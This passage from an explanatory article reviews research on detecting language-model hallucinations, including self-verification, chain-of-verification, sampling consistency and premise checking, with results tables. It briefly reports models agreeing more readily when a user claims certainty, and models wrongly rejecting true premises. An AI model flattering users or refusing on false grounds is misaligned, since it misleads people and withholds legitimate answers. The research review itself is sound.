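The evidence for this cause is less direct than for the others. Kadavath and colleagues found that the probabilities of one model trained on human preferences were badly miscalibrated, meaning they did not match how often its answers were right. Flattening the probabilities with a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed this, which implies that the model had been overconfident. The researchers expected this because such training concentrates a model's probability on the replies that earn the most reward.

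Wording also affects how often models agree. Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024), in *Belief in the Machine*, tested fifteen models on 1,000 sentences, half of them true. When the user wrote "I know that" before a statement and then asked if it was true, accuracy was 92.1%, against 85.7% without such a cue. The higher figure doesn't show better judgment, because they scored the "I know" version only on true statements, where yes is always the right answer. The user's claim to know added no information about the statement. A user who sounds certain will probably get more yeses about invented things too, though the experiment didn't measure that or isolate training as the cause.

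### The verdict draws on the same missing knowledge

Even in a fresh session with a neutral question, the model can draw only on what it learned in training. Kadavath and colleagues tested P(True) on Anthropic models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters, using trivia, arithmetic, missing-word puzzles, mathematical word problems and programming tasks. When the prompt contained no worked examples, P(True) was typically close to 50%, which gave little indication of whether the answer was true.

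Models also had more difficulty judging their own answers than those written by others. Answers from smaller models were easier to sort into right and wrong, whichever model judged them. Kadavath and colleagues suggest that a model's own answers may fall near the boundary between what it accepts and what it rejects, or that the model may be overconfident about them. A model also has no built-in way to tell whether it wrote a given text.

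Adding twenty worked examples to the prompt made the model's probabilities better calibrated, but did less to help it rank right answers above wrong ones. Showing the model five of its own samples before asking about one of them significantly improved its judgement on short answers, and helped less on long ones. In the paper's example, the question is who the third US president was, and the model must judge the answer James Monroe after being shown the samples James Monroe, Thomas Jefferson, John Adams, Thomas Jefferson and George Washington. This combines self-verification with a self-consistency check, because the prompt shows where the model's answers disagree.

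Larger models were better at judging their own answers in almost every test, and answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were right far more often than the average answer. But P(True) did worse than semantic entropy in the comparison by Farquhar and colleagues.

A more recent test shows how much the result depends on the questions. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, Phalod (2026) gave five small open models multiple-choice questions from ARC-Challenge, which has hard science questions, and TruthfulQA, which has questions that invite common misconceptions. Each model chose the option with the highest average log probability per token, then judged in a separate prompt whether its choice was correct. Phalod compared this verdict with two scores that need no second prompt, one based on the average log probability of the option's tokens and the other on the total. The figures are AUROCs.

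| Questions and model | Average probability | Total probability | Self-verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Science** | | | |
| Qwen 7B | 0.555 | 0.753 | 0.886 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 0.557 | 0.693 | 0.765 |
| Phi-2 | 0.547 | 0.693 | 0.759 |
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 0.484 | 0.537 | 0.525 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 8B version | 0.511 | 0.533 | 0.463 |
| **Misconceptions** | | | |
| Qwen 7B | 0.593 | 0.742 | 0.667 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 0.611 | 0.634 | 0.548 |
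| Phi-2 | 0.590 | 0.659 | 0.608 |
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 0.562 | 0.503 | 0.363 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 8B version | 0.614 | 0.578 | 0.494 |

On science questions, self-verification raised Qwen 7B's score from 0.555 to 0.886. Because 0.555 is barely better than guessing, the gain over total probability, which scored 0.753, is a fairer measure of what the second prompt adds. Among the half of its answers that Qwen 7B rated most likely to be correct, 12.1% were wrong, compared with 36.2% when the half was chosen by average probability and 14.8% when it was chosen by total probability.

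On misconceptions, total probability beat self-verification for every model, and three of the five did worse with self-verification than with average probability. TinyLlama's self-verification did worse than guessing, so it tended to rate its wrong answers above its right ones. A model that has learned a popular falsehood will probably choose it and then rate it as true. An invented detail that the model rates as very plausible could pass the check in the same way.

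Phalod's experiment is less informative about weak models, because TinyLlama and the DeepSeek model got only about 28% of the science questions right, close to guessing among four options. The DeepSeek model normally reasons at length before it answers, but it could not do so here. Neither collection includes questions about things that don't exist, and free-form answers may behave differently from multiple-choice answers.

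### Wording and setting

The first step is to ask the model about a single claim from its answer in a new conversation. Zhang and colleagues asked about each factor separately instead of asking whether the whole explanation was right. Chain-of-verification, described in the next section, uses separate questions like these in a longer procedure.

| Wording | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| "Are you sure it began in 2004?" (same conversation) | The earlier answer supports itself, and the reply may follow the user's tone |
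| "I know it began in 2004. Is that true?" | The claim to know makes a yes more likely |
| "Did it begin in 1998, 2004, 2011 or none of these?" | The model may avoid the last option |
| "In what year did it begin?" (fresh session) | The question assumes that the conference exists, so one answer proves nothing, but several can be compared |
| "Does a conference called Methods in Intelligent Human exist? Answer yes, no or cannot tell." (fresh session) | The question leaves existence open and allows the model to be unsure |

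Kadavath and colleagues found that accuracy fell sharply when they replaced the last option of multiple-choice questions with "none of the above". Even their largest model chose that option too rarely, so it is better to ask about each year separately as true or false.

Asking the model to reason before its verdict helps when a claim takes several steps to check. When Zhang and colleagues added "Let's think step by step", the models answered every question about senators correctly and made errors on at most 10% of the questions about prime numbers and 30% of those about flights. A model told to list what it knows about an invented conference first may make up a founder and a venue, then treat them as evidence that the conference exists. Zhang and colleagues' experiment did not cover this case, but GPT-4's remaining errors were based on claims that it would reject about 95% of the time if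 asked about them separately. The plain question in the last row of the table is probably safer for checking whether something exists.

Small changes in wording can also alter the result for no obvious reason. When Phalod rewrote the prompt as a request to audit the answer, Qwen 1.5B's AUROC on misconceptions rose from 0.548 to 0.620, while Qwen 7B's barely changed. Anyone who plans to use a self-check often should test two or three wordings on the model they will use, with a mix of real and invented names.

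If the model still says yes, the most useful follow-up is to ask where the entity is recorded and then look there. ChatGPT told Schwartz that *Varghese* was in Westlaw and LexisNexis, but his firm subscribed to neither. The clerk of the appeals court later confirmed that no one named Varghese had been a party to a case there since its electronic records began in 2010.

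## Chain-of-verification: drafting, questioning and revising

Asking about each claim in a new conversation is slow when an answer contains ten claims. In *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023) had the model ask these questions itself. Their procedure returns a corrected text, whereas the detectors in the earlier sections return a score.

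### The four steps

1. The model drafts an answer to the user's question.
2. It reads the question and the draft and writes checking questions about the draft's claims.
3. It answers the checking questions.
4. It rewrites the draft in the light of those answers.

In the chain-of-verification paper's illustration, a model's draft list of politicians born in New York includes Hillary Clinton, Donald Trump and Michael Bloomberg. The model then answers "Chicago" when asked "Where was Hillary Clinton born?" and "Boston" when asked the same about Bloomberg, so it drops both from the revised list.

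The procedure relies on models being more accurate when they answer a short question than when they address the same point in a long answer. On list questions like this one, only about 17% of the names in drafts by Llama 65B, an open model from Meta, were correct, but the model answered about 70% of the individual checking questions correctly. This comparison makes the method look slightly better than it is, because recalling where one person was born is easier than thinking of people born in a given city.

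### Four ways to answer the checking questions

Dhuliawala and colleagues tried four versions of the third step.

| Version | What the model sees while it answers |
|---|---|
| Joint | The draft and all the questions, in one prompt |
| Two-step | All the questions, without the draft |
| Factored | One question at a time, without the draft |
| Factor+revise | The same as factored, then a separate prompt for each question that compares the answer with the draft |

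As the previous section explained, a model is more likely to repeat a claim that is already in the conversation. Suppose a model is asked for the first year of the invented conference Methods in Intelligent Human. In the factored version, where it sees only the question, it has a 40% chance of answering 2004. In the joint version, where it also sees a draft containing 2004, the chance is 90% (both figures are made up). Either version would confirm the invented year whenever the model answered 2004.

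The model writes the questions after reading the draft, so details from the draft can still leak into them. A yes-or-no question repeats the whole claim. ChatGPT gave 29 July 1957 when asked for the birthday of the Japanese politician Fumio Kishida, but said yes when asked whether he was born on 27 July 1957. On one set of list questions, the factored version had a precision (the share of listed names that were right) of 0.22 with open questions and 0.19 with yes-or-no questions. In the joint version the format made no difference, probably because the model could already see the draft.

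The comparison prompt in factor+revise labels each claim consistent, inconsistent or partly consistent with the answer to its checking question. This works only if the question asks about the same fact as the claim, which is not the case in one of Dhuliawala and colleagues' examples. The draft says that the Mexican-American War followed the US annexation of Texas in 1845. The checking question asks when Texas seceded from Mexico, the answer is 1836, and Dhuliawala and colleagues expect the model to report an inconsistency. Both dates are right, since Texas was independent in between, so the model would delete a true statement.

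### The 2023 results

The experiments compared Llama 65B's drafts with its revised answers. Meta had not trained this model to follow instructions, so every prompt included worked examples. The program always picked the most likely next token.

The list questions came in two sets. The easier set had 56 questions about people of a given profession born in a given city, with answers from the database Wikidata. The harder set had 55 questions made from Wikipedia categories, such as Mexican animated horror films. The table gives the precision and the average number of right and wrong names per list.

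| Version | Easier: precision | Right | Wrong | Harder: precision | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft only | 0.17 | 0.59 | 2.95 | 0.12 | 0.55 | 4.05 |
| Joint | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.98 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 1.69 |
| Two-step | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Factored | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.79 | 0.22 | 0.52 | 1.52 |

On the easier lists, the two-step version removed 77% of the wrong names and 36% of the right ones. Dhuliawala and colleagues call the loss of right names relatively small, which understates it. One of the two-step figures for the harder lists must be a mistake, because 0.50 right names and 0.52 wrong ones would give a precision of 0.49, not the reported value.

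In the closed-book test, the model had no documents to consult and answered 418 questions with several short answers each, such as who invented the printing press and when. The score was F1, which combines precision with recall (the share of the correct answers that the model gave). F1 rose from 0.39 for the drafts to 0.46 with the joint version and 0.48 with the factored one. Recall rose from 0.38 to 0.46, so on this test the revision added right answers as well as removing wrong ones.

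For biographies, Dhuliawala and colleagues used FActScore, the percentage of a text's facts that an automatic checker finds supported. The last two columns are estimates, made by multiplying the score by the average number of facts.

| Version | FActScore | Facts per biography | Right facts | Wrong facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft only | 55.9 | 16.6 | 9.3 | 7.3 |
| Joint | 60.8 | 12.8 | 7.8 | 5.0 |
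| Factored | 63.7 | 11.7 | 7.5 | 4.2 |
| Factor+revise | 71.4 | 12.3 | 8.8 | 3.5 |

Factor+revise removed about half of the wrong facts and only about one in twenty of the right ones, while the factored version without the comparison removed one in five of the right ones. The best version scored above ChatGPT (58.7) and the search-based service PerplexityAI (61.6), although PerplexityAI did better on very rare facts.

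### Tests on newer models

Later comparisons are less favourable. In *Improving Factuality with Explicit Working Memory*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2024) ran factor+revise on two Llama 3.1 models as a baseline for their own method, using four sets of prompts that call for long factual answers. They scored the answers with VeriScore F1, which depends on both the share of a text's claims that Google results support and whether the text has enough supported claims.

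| Model and method | LongFact | Fava | AlpacaFact | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3.1 70B** | 64.3 | 52.0 | 63.8 | 37.1 |
| Chain-of-verification | 63.8 | 49.5 | 61.5 | 37.7 |
| Chain-of-verification with retrieved passages | 67.4 | 52.6 | 64.0 | 38.2 |
| Retrieved passages only | 72.7 | 56.8 | 66.0 | 43.8 |
| **Llama 3.1 8B** | 63.1 | 51.0 | 65.3 | 28.9 |
| Chain-of-verification | 44.1 | 38.7 | 51.3 | 25.1 |
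| Chain-of-verification with retrieved passages | 53.5 | 39.5 | 54.6 | 29.1 |
| Retrieved passages only | 65.9 | 51.8 | 63.9 | 41.4 |

Without retrieval, the procedure made little difference to the large model and clearly harmed the small one. Chen and colleagues explain that it often produced shorter answers, which were precise but left out too much. Their prompts asked for as many specific details as possible, so deleting details lowers the score, whereas it did not in FActScore as used in 2023. For a reader who mainly wants fewer false statements, the procedure would do less harm than the scores in the table suggest. Chen and colleagues also adapted a public implementation of the procedure, which may not match the original.

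In the newest test, *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*, Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026) gave 528 prompts about molecules and crystals to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek v4 Pro and Qwen3-235B. Chain-of-verification without outside data did not close the error gap on any type of claim. A simpler procedure, in which the model critiqued and revised its own answer, raised the error rate on one type of claim, formation energies (the energy change when a compound forms from its elements). The rate rose from 31% to 38% because the revisions made 55 right answers wrong and corrected 35 wrong ones.

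By contrast, *Enhancing Factual Accuracy and Citation Generation in LLMs via Multi-Stage Self-Verification* (2025) reports that, compared with ordinary step-by-step prompting, a related procedure raised GPT-4's factual accuracy on complex questions from 78% to 88% and Llama 3's from 68% to 78%. These figures come from the procedure's developers, who tested older models than Polat and colleagues did.

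### What a revision can repair

Polat and colleagues give a formula that helps explain the mixed results. It covers claims that the model states both before and after the revision:

e₁ = e₀(1 − d·r) + (1 − e₀)·f·b

Here e₀ and e₁ are the shares of claims that are wrong in the draft and after revision. The check flags a share d of the wrong claims, and the revision corrects a share r of those flagged. The check also flags a share f of the right claims, and the revision makes a share b of those flagged wrong.

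For molecular formulas, Polat and colleagues measured e₀ = 0.22, d = 0.82 and r = 0.97. Without the second term, these values give a predicted error rate of 4.5% after revision, and they observed 4%. The value of r was high because their system looked up the right formula in a database and gave it to the model.

Without a database, r depends on what the model has learned. If it has partly learned a formula and gets it right on half of its second attempts, the error rate falls from 22% to 13%. If it never learned the formula, r is close to zero and the error rate stays at 22%, or rises if revision makes some right answers wrong. Polat and colleagues saw something similar when a model rewrote formation energies on which its samples disagreed, without receiving a reference value. Only 46% of the rewritten values were right.

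Chain-of-verification can therefore correct a detail that the model has learned but misstated. For example, a long answer might say that the real conference Computational Methods in Systems Biology began in 2005, while the model answers 2003 when asked about that conference alone. If the model has learned nothing about an entity, the revision can at most withdraw the claim. The formula leaves out withdrawn claims, even though withdrawing claims accounts for most of the gain on the list questions.

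The revision also goes unchecked, and rewriting may bring in new details. In *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?*, Banerjee, Wangsajaya and colleagues (2025) found that two Llama models wrote stories with roughly 5 to 8% more varied wording when using chain-of-verification, but they did not measure accuracy.

### An invented conference, checked twice

Both runs below are made-up examples. A user asks about Methods in Intelligent Human, and the model drafts: "Methods in Intelligent Human is a conference series that Karl Lindner founded in 2004. The first meeting took place in Vienna." In the first run, the model uses the factor+revise variant.

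| Checking question | Answer | Comparison with the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who founded Methods in Intelligent Human? | Maria Oberhofer | Inconsistent |
| In what year did it first take place? | 1998 | Inconsistent |
| Where was the first meeting? | Vienna | Consistent |

The revised answer reads: "Methods in Intelligent Human is a conference series whose first meeting took place in Vienna." The revision removed two invented details, but a reader would still believe the conference exists, because every question assumed it did. If the checking answers had repeated the founder and year, the whole draft would have survived. Dhuliawala and colleagues' prompt for the final step presents the checking answers as coming "from another source", which makes Vienna look independently confirmed.

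Unlike the first run, the second starts with the question of whether the conference exists and samples five answers to each of the other questions at temperature 1.

| Checking question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Does a conference called Methods in Intelligent Human exist? Answer yes, no or cannot tell. | Yes |
| Who founded it? | Maria Oberhofer, Karl Lindner, Hans Weber, Maria Oberhofer, Peter Falk |
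| In what year did it first take place? | 1998, 2011, 2004, 1998, 2007 |
| Where was the first meeting? | Vienna, Vienna, Berlin, Vienna, Zurich |

If the model had answered "no" or "cannot tell", the procedure could have stopped there. Here it wrongly answers "yes", but its answers about the founders and years disagree so much that the draft should be revised to "I can't confirm that this conference exists." The answers about the city would have been weak evidence on their own, since three of the five match the draft.

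The chance of confirming a draft depends heavily on how many matches are required. If the model gives 2004 in 40% of its answers, a single fresh answer confirms the draft 40% of the time. Requiring at least three matches out of five lowers this only to 32%, and requiring at least four lowers it to 9%. Dhuliawala and colleagues tested neither change.

### The price of questioning the premise

A model that checks a question's premises will also reject some true ones. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, measured this by giving models the premises of 600 questions made from Wikidata facts. Half of the premises were true. Without outside evidence, Gemini 3 Flash rejected 92% of the false premises and accepted 74% of the true ones. Llama 3 8B rejected 96% of the false premises but accepted only 23% of the true ones. On questions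 about cancer, Gemini accepted only 33% of the true premises.

Wang and colleagues also read 100 questions that people had put to chatbots and found a false premise in about 13. If each question had one premise, Gemini would reject 12 false premises and about 23 true ones, so two in three of its objections would be wrong. When scores were weighted to match this rate of false premises, answering the question directly did better than every method that looked for false premises.

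Most of the false statements in this test linked real things wrongly, and a made-up name may be easier or harder to spot. Even so, if the model says the conference doesn't exist, it is better to look the conference up than to refuse an answer.

### Adding outside data

Dhuliawala and colleagues did not use a search engine, though they expected that one would help. Joseph (2025), in *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, warns that chain-of-verification without external data may validate wrong answers, but does not measure how often this happens. Kishida's birthday is a small example of the problem.

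Joseph reports that adding retrieved documents improved factual accuracy by 28% on engineering tasks, but this cannot count as separate evidence. All nine scores in Joseph's main comparison also appear in Dhuliawala and colleagues' results, where they are reported for other methods and data. For example, Joseph gives chain-of-verification alone a FActScore of 55.9, which is the score Dhuliawala and colleagues reported in 2023 for Llama 65B's unchecked drafts.

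Chen and colleagues found that, with retrieved passages, the procedure scored 0.2 to 3.1 points higher than the unchecked 70B model on all four sets of prompts. But putting the passages in the first prompt and skipping verification did better every time, for both models. When search is available, it is probably better to use it before drafting.

Polat and colleagues checked claims after the model had written a draft. Their program extracted each claim, compared it with databases such as PubChem, and gave the model the right value only when the claim didn't match. This cut the error rate for molecular formulas from 22% to 4% and took less than a third of the lookups needed to search for every prompt. Most of the gain came from Qwen3-235B, which went from 46% to 1%, and DeepSeek v4 Pro, which went from 20% to 2%. GPT-5.5 had started at 1%.

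Lookups also helped models decline to answer. When a program had to find each material by name, it covered only about a fifth of the entries for crystals and formation energies, and the models then gave no definite answer in 56 to 59% of cases. Declining was a drawback here because the materials were real, but it would be the right response to a question about an invented conference.

### Training the procedure into the model

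*Do I Really Know?* trains models to run a similar chain by themselves. The model answers a question, writes a checking question, answers that without relying on its first answer, and then answers the original question again. If its two answers to the original question disagree, it abstains. The training examples contained false answers, which the model could have learned as facts, so the training objective excluded those passages.

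The table shows the percentages of trivia questions that models answered correctly and incorrectly. They abstained on the rest. The last two columns show results for the sampling rule from the section on SelfCheckGPT, under which a model abstains unless enough of its other samples support its first answer.

| Model | Untrained: right | Wrong | Trained: right | Wrong | Sampling: right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
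| Gemma 2 9B | 77.0 | 22.0 | 74.3 | 9.7 | 74.0 | 11.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 67.1 | 32.2 | 60.9 | 9.8 | 54.9 | 6.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.9 | 14.8 | 75.0 | 10.1 | 58.4 | 2.1 |

Training kept more right answers than sampling did, but for Llama it removed only a third of the wrong ones. A model should abstain in the same way when asked about an invented entity, but every trivia question in the training had a real answer, so it is unclear how well the learned abstention would carry over.

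### The cost in model calls

If each claim gets one checking question, the factored version takes three calls plus one per claim, and factor+revise takes three plus two per claim. The table assumes a draft with ten claims.

| Method | Model calls |
|---|---|
| Joint | 3 |
| Two-step | 4 |
| SelfCheckGPT with five samples and an entailment classifier | 6 |
| Factored | 13 |
| Factor+revise | 23 |
| Factored, with each question asked five times | 53 |
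| Semantic entropy, claim by claim | About 200 |

Checking questions have short answers, so answering ten of them may take less compute than generating a few more samples of a long biography. The model can also answer them in parallel, although the user still waits for the draft, the questions, the answers and the revision in turn. For biographies, Dhuliawala and colleagues had the model plan its questions sentence by sentence, which adds model calls.

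If a user only wants to know whether to trust an answer, sampling five answers can provide a warning with less computation than factor+revise. Factor+revise makes more sense for repairing a long text about a well-documented subject. Asking whether the entity exists takes a single call, and doing so before drafting can make all the other calls unnecessary.

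## When the model repeats the same invention every time

Comparing samples cannot expose a consistent fabrication, such as the same invented first year for Methods in Intelligent Human in every answer.

Farquhar and colleagues, who developed semantic entropy, write that their method "does not help when LLM outputs are systematically bad". In the University of Oxford press release *Major research into ‘hallucinating’ generative models advances reliability of artificial intelligence*, Sebastian Farquhar said: "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that." He added that AI's most dangerous failures are confident and systematic.

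For this reason, Farquhar and colleagues call their average AUROC of 0.79 a lower bound. The method may well do better on arbitrary errors alone, but a user who cannot tell those from repeated errors gets 0.79 on average. Farquhar and colleagues also argue that arbitrary errors must be a main category, because a classifier trained on the model's internal activations can detect repeated errors too and still did worse than their method. That argument is weak, because a poor classifier could do worse even if repeated errors were common.

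### Why the samples agree

Samples can agree on something false for several reasons, and each leaves a somewhat different pattern.

| Cause | What the samples look like | What tends to change them |
|---|---|---|
| The name suggests the detail | They agree on what the name implies and differ on the rest | Asking about other details |
| A widespread misconception | They agree under nearly every wording | Outside evidence |
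| A false claim in the training text | They agree even on arbitrary details, such as a page number | Outside evidence |
| A prompt that favours one answer | They agree under that prompt and differ from answers to another | Different wording |
| Little randomness, from training or settings | They agree on almost everything, even names the user has just made up | A higher temperature, if the service allows it |

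### A name that suggests its own details

Suppose a user asks about "the Battle of Grauwitz Bridge in 1759", a battle made up for this example. The place sounds German, and in 1759 Prussia was fighting the Seven Years' War. A model can therefore guess the war, the armies and perhaps a commander without having read a word about the battle. Five samples, also made up, might look like this:

| Detail | Answers in five samples | Semantic entropy |
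|---|---|---|
| War | Seven Years' War (all five) | 0 |
| Armies | Prussia and Austria (four), Prussia and Russia | 0.50 |
| Prussian commander | Frederick the Great (three), Prince Henry (two) | 0.67 |
| Enemy commander | Daun (two), Laudon, Lacy, Saltykov | 1.33 |
| Prussian losses | 900, 1,500, 2,400, 3,200, 6,000 | 1.61 |

A user who asked only about the war would see the answers agree perfectly, even though the battle never happened. Averaging the five scores gives 0.82, about half the maximum, so the invention could pass a lenient cut-off. The model would make the same guesses about a real but obscure battle of 1759 and would usually be right. Agreement on details that the name implies is therefore almost no evidence of whether the battle is real.

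GPT-4 made a similar inference when it credited an invented operations research title to the authors of a real textbook.

### False claims in the training text

A model that has learned a popular falsehood will repeat it as readily as a fact. Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, measured how often this happens by changing prompts in ways that shouldn't affect the answer. They tested 16 open models on eight sets of questions, mostly multiple-choice. Depending on the set, they shuffled the answer options or the worked examples in the prompt, or paraphrased the text.

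They call the share of questions on which a model's choice changed at least once "ambiguity". The table shows results on TruthfulQA's questions about misconceptions and on Med-HALT, a set of medical questions.

| Model | TruthfulQA: correct | Ambiguity | Med-HALT: correct | Ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 12B | 20.3% | 19.6% | 28.2% | 50.1% |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 33.0% | 21.8% | 34.8% | 60.5% |
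| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 39.3% | 17.1% | 34.6% | 31.0% |

On TruthfulQA, most wrong answers stayed the same under every change of prompt. On Med-HALT, many more of the wrong answers looked like guesses. The two Llama models got about the same share of medical questions right, but Llama 2 changed its choice on twice as many questions as the other, a difference that accuracy alone would not show.

The contrast between the two question sets is probably somewhat exaggerated. Ganesh and colleagues shuffled the answer options for Med-HALT but only the worked examples for TruthfulQA, which is a gentler change. Some of the persistent errors might have disappeared if the questions had been reworded.

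One of their medical examples shows why persistence matters. A pregnant woman has symptoms of Lyme disease, and the model must choose a drug. Llama 3 8B gave different answers as the order of the options changed, which might at least alert a doctor. Its Instruct version chose tetracycline every time, although that drug has known risks in pregnancy.

Training text can also contain false claims about things that do not exist. The Zenodo records from nonexistent journals are one source, and sixteen papers that cited AugMix under the wrong title are a similar case. A model trained on such text could learn a false title with a year and author list, and give all three consistently. Its samples would look like those for a real paper. Asking for obscure details would not help, because the model would have learned those too.

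### A prompt that favours one answer

A prompt can also push a model towards an error on a question that it can answer. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, and Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, looked for such errors in versions of Llama, Mistral and Gemma. Both papers use the same basic design:

1. The model answers a trivia question or a question that someone typed into Google. It answers six times, once with the most likely words and five times at temperature 0.5.
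2. If all six answers are right, the researchers count the fact as known.
3. They ask the question again after some introductory text, and record any wrong answer.
4. They measure how certain the model was of that wrong answer, using the probability of its first token, the gap between the two most likely first tokens, and semantic entropy.

One introduction is written in the voice of a child who needs help with a school project. Another is a story, with spelling mistakes, about two students who only need to pass a test. *HACK* adds prompts that demand accuracy and 56 ordinary prompts that human judges rated as neutral.

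In *HACK*, the models got between 4% and 14% of the questions whose answers they knew wrong, depending on the model, the questions and the introduction. Even instructions to be accurate caused errors. Llama 3.1 8B named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but switched to the Arctic fox when told to be "truthful and meticulously accurate". Mistral 7B changed its answer for the location of the Java Trench from the Indian Ocean to the Pacific after a similar instruction.

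Under ordinary prompts, between 9% and 43% of the errors on known facts came with high certainty. To separate high from low certainty, the researchers chose the cut-off that best divided right answers from wrong ones, using equal numbers of each. They used equal numbers because a cut-off based on the natural mix would have counted more errors as certain and inflated the result.

Samples drawn under only one of these prompts could agree closely on a wrong answer. Changing the prompt would often expose the error. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi and colleagues compared the questions that produced confident errors after the child's request with those that produced them after the students' story. When they measured certainty by semantic entropy, the overlap was 7 to 27%, compared with 3 to 11% for randomly chosen errors. Confident errors therefore recur on the same questions more often than chance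 would predict, but most do not recur with high certainty under the other prompt.

### Little variety between samples

Samples can also agree because the model nearly always gives its most likely answer. Developers often train a base model further to follow instructions, which seems to raise the probability it gives its errors. With the child's request, about 20% of the errors by the base version of Mistral 7B had a first-token probability of 0.5 or more. For the instruction-trained version, about 20% had a probability of 0.9 or more.

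If the first word of a wrong answer has a probability of 0.5, five samples all start with it about 3% of the time. At 0.9, this rises to 59%. Unless the answer is a single word, the samples can still differ in later words.

The table gives the percentage of Mistral's errors under ordinary prompts that *HACK* counts as highly certain.

| Measure of certainty | Trivia: base | Trivia: Instruct | Google questions: base | Google questions: Instruct |
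|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-token probability | 17.6 | 22.4 | 39.6 | 28.7 |
| Gap between the top two tokens | 18.1 | 21.8 | 42.1 | 27.2 |
| Semantic entropy | 11.2 | 22.8 | 20.0 | 31.2 |

Semantic entropy is the measure closest to what a user sees when comparing samples. The share of errors made with high certainty, as measured by semantic entropy, doubled on trivia and rose by half on the Google questions. The share fell on the Google questions under the other two measures. Simhi and colleagues set the cut-offs to suit each model, which may partly explain the mixed result.

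Neither paper separates training on human preferences from other instruction training, such as learning from example conversations. The result fits the overconfidence that Kadavath and colleagues found in a preference-trained model, but it doesn't identify the cause. Gemma 2 27B was at least as certain of its errors as the smaller 9B version.

Sampling settings can also remove variety. Nucleus sampling picks each token at random from the smallest group of most likely tokens whose combined probability reaches a set level. Farquhar and colleagues set this level at 0.9, so a token with at least that probability is the only candidate, and the program always picks it, even at temperature 1. They found that their method was not particularly sensitive to the details of sampling, but it is still better to switch nucleus sampling off for the comparison samples where possible.

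As a simple control, the user can ask the same kind of question about two or three names they have just made up. If five samples agree on those as well, agreement on the suspect name is very weak evidence that the details are true. No study cited here tested this control, but it requires only a few short answers.

### Detectors follow consistency more than truth

Ganesh and colleagues tested whether four detection scores separate right answers from wrong ones, or only stable answers from changeable ones. Perplexity and entropy measure how unpredictable the text is, surprisal uses the similarity between internal representations, and the fourth score adapts the idea behind SelfCheckGPT.

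For each of the 16 models, the study averaged a detector's scores over the right answers and over the wrong ones. A statistical test then checked whether the 16 differences between these averages were centred on zero. A small p-value is evidence that the detector's average score differed between right and wrong answers. The study repeated the test with answers that stayed the same across prompts and with answers that changed.

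| Questions | Entropy: right or wrong | Entropy: stable or changing | SelfCheck: right or wrong | SelfCheck: stable or changing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.063 | <0.001 | 0.065 | <0.001 |
| Wiki-FACTOR | <0.001 | <0.001 | 0.001 | 0.058 |
| Med-HALT | 0.404 | <0.001 | 0.003 | <0.001 |

Ganesh and colleagues conclude that detectors detect consistency and not correctness, but their results support a weaker claim. Across all four detectors and three sets of questions, 11 of 12 tests for consistency had a p-value below 0.05, but so did 6 of the 12 tests for correctness. On Wiki-FACTOR, where models pick the true version of a statement based on Wikipedia, the SelfCheck score separated right answers from wrong ones better than it separated stable answers from changing ones.

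None of the four detectors clearly separated right answers from wrong ones on TruthfulQA, the set on which models repeat their errors most.

The test also can't show how well a detector sorts individual answers, because it compares averages. All the questions were multiple-choice, the newest models were versions of Llama 3, and Ganesh and colleagues did not include semantic entropy.

### Rewording the question about ten times

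Kim and colleagues reworded questions to find out which errors a model can correct. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on short factual questions from TriviaQA and SimpleQA. For each question, a language model wrote 30 rewordings with the same meaning and no added hints. The researchers combined these with three instructions asking for a short answer and five sampling settings, for a total of 450 combinations per question. A second version of the test added an instruction that ended "If uncertain, say: I don't know."

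About ten rewordings gave nearly the same classification as all 30, with a kappa of about 0.8. Results for three other models levelled off at a similar number. Kim and colleagues therefore recommend ten rewordings with little or no randomness. A single rewording is far too few, because when a model could answer a question it had first got wrong, the right answer typically came up in only 17% of rewordings for Gemma and 13% for Llama. If each rewording succeeds independently at those rates, ten rewordings produce at least one right answer 84% of the time for Gemma and 75% for Llama.

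Rewording mattered more than resampling. Llama's answers under different sampling settings had identical text only 34% of the time, but the resulting classifications agreed 85% of the time, so much of the variety between samples was only in the wording.

Kim and colleagues then re-evaluated 14 methods for detecting or correcting errors, including SelfCheckGPT, giving each method only the original question. The table shows how common each kind of wrong answer was and how often the seven uncertainty-based detectors missed it.

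| Kind of wrong answer | Share | Missed | Share when "I don't know" was an option | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confabulation: wrong under every rewording, and never unsure | 36% | 34.2% | 4% | 50.4% |
| Semantic illusion: right under at least one rewording | 62% | 35.6% | 64% | 35.9% |
| Expressed uncertainty: never right, but unsure at least once | 2% | 22.9% | 32% | 30.8% |

When an instruction allowed models to say "I don't know", most of their confabulations became expressions of uncertainty. The detectors missed half of the few that remained, which models asserted even though they could decline. That figure is uncertain because it covers only 4% of the wrong answers and the detectors differed greatly (a standard deviation of 33.5 points). Without the instruction, the detectors missed confabulations no more often than semantic illusions.

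One reason may be that Kim and colleagues also count wrong answers that vary between samples as confabulations, and methods that compare samples can flag those. The miss rate for consistent fabrications alone may be much higher than the average for the whole category.

The detectors also gave their highest average suspicion score to answers that expressed uncertainty (0.61), followed by confabulations (0.54) and semantic illusions (0.43). A detector can therefore look effective by flagging answers in which the model has already expressed doubt. Most published results would not show this. Kim and colleagues reviewed 91 papers and found that only 35% defined hallucination as a confident or plausible error.

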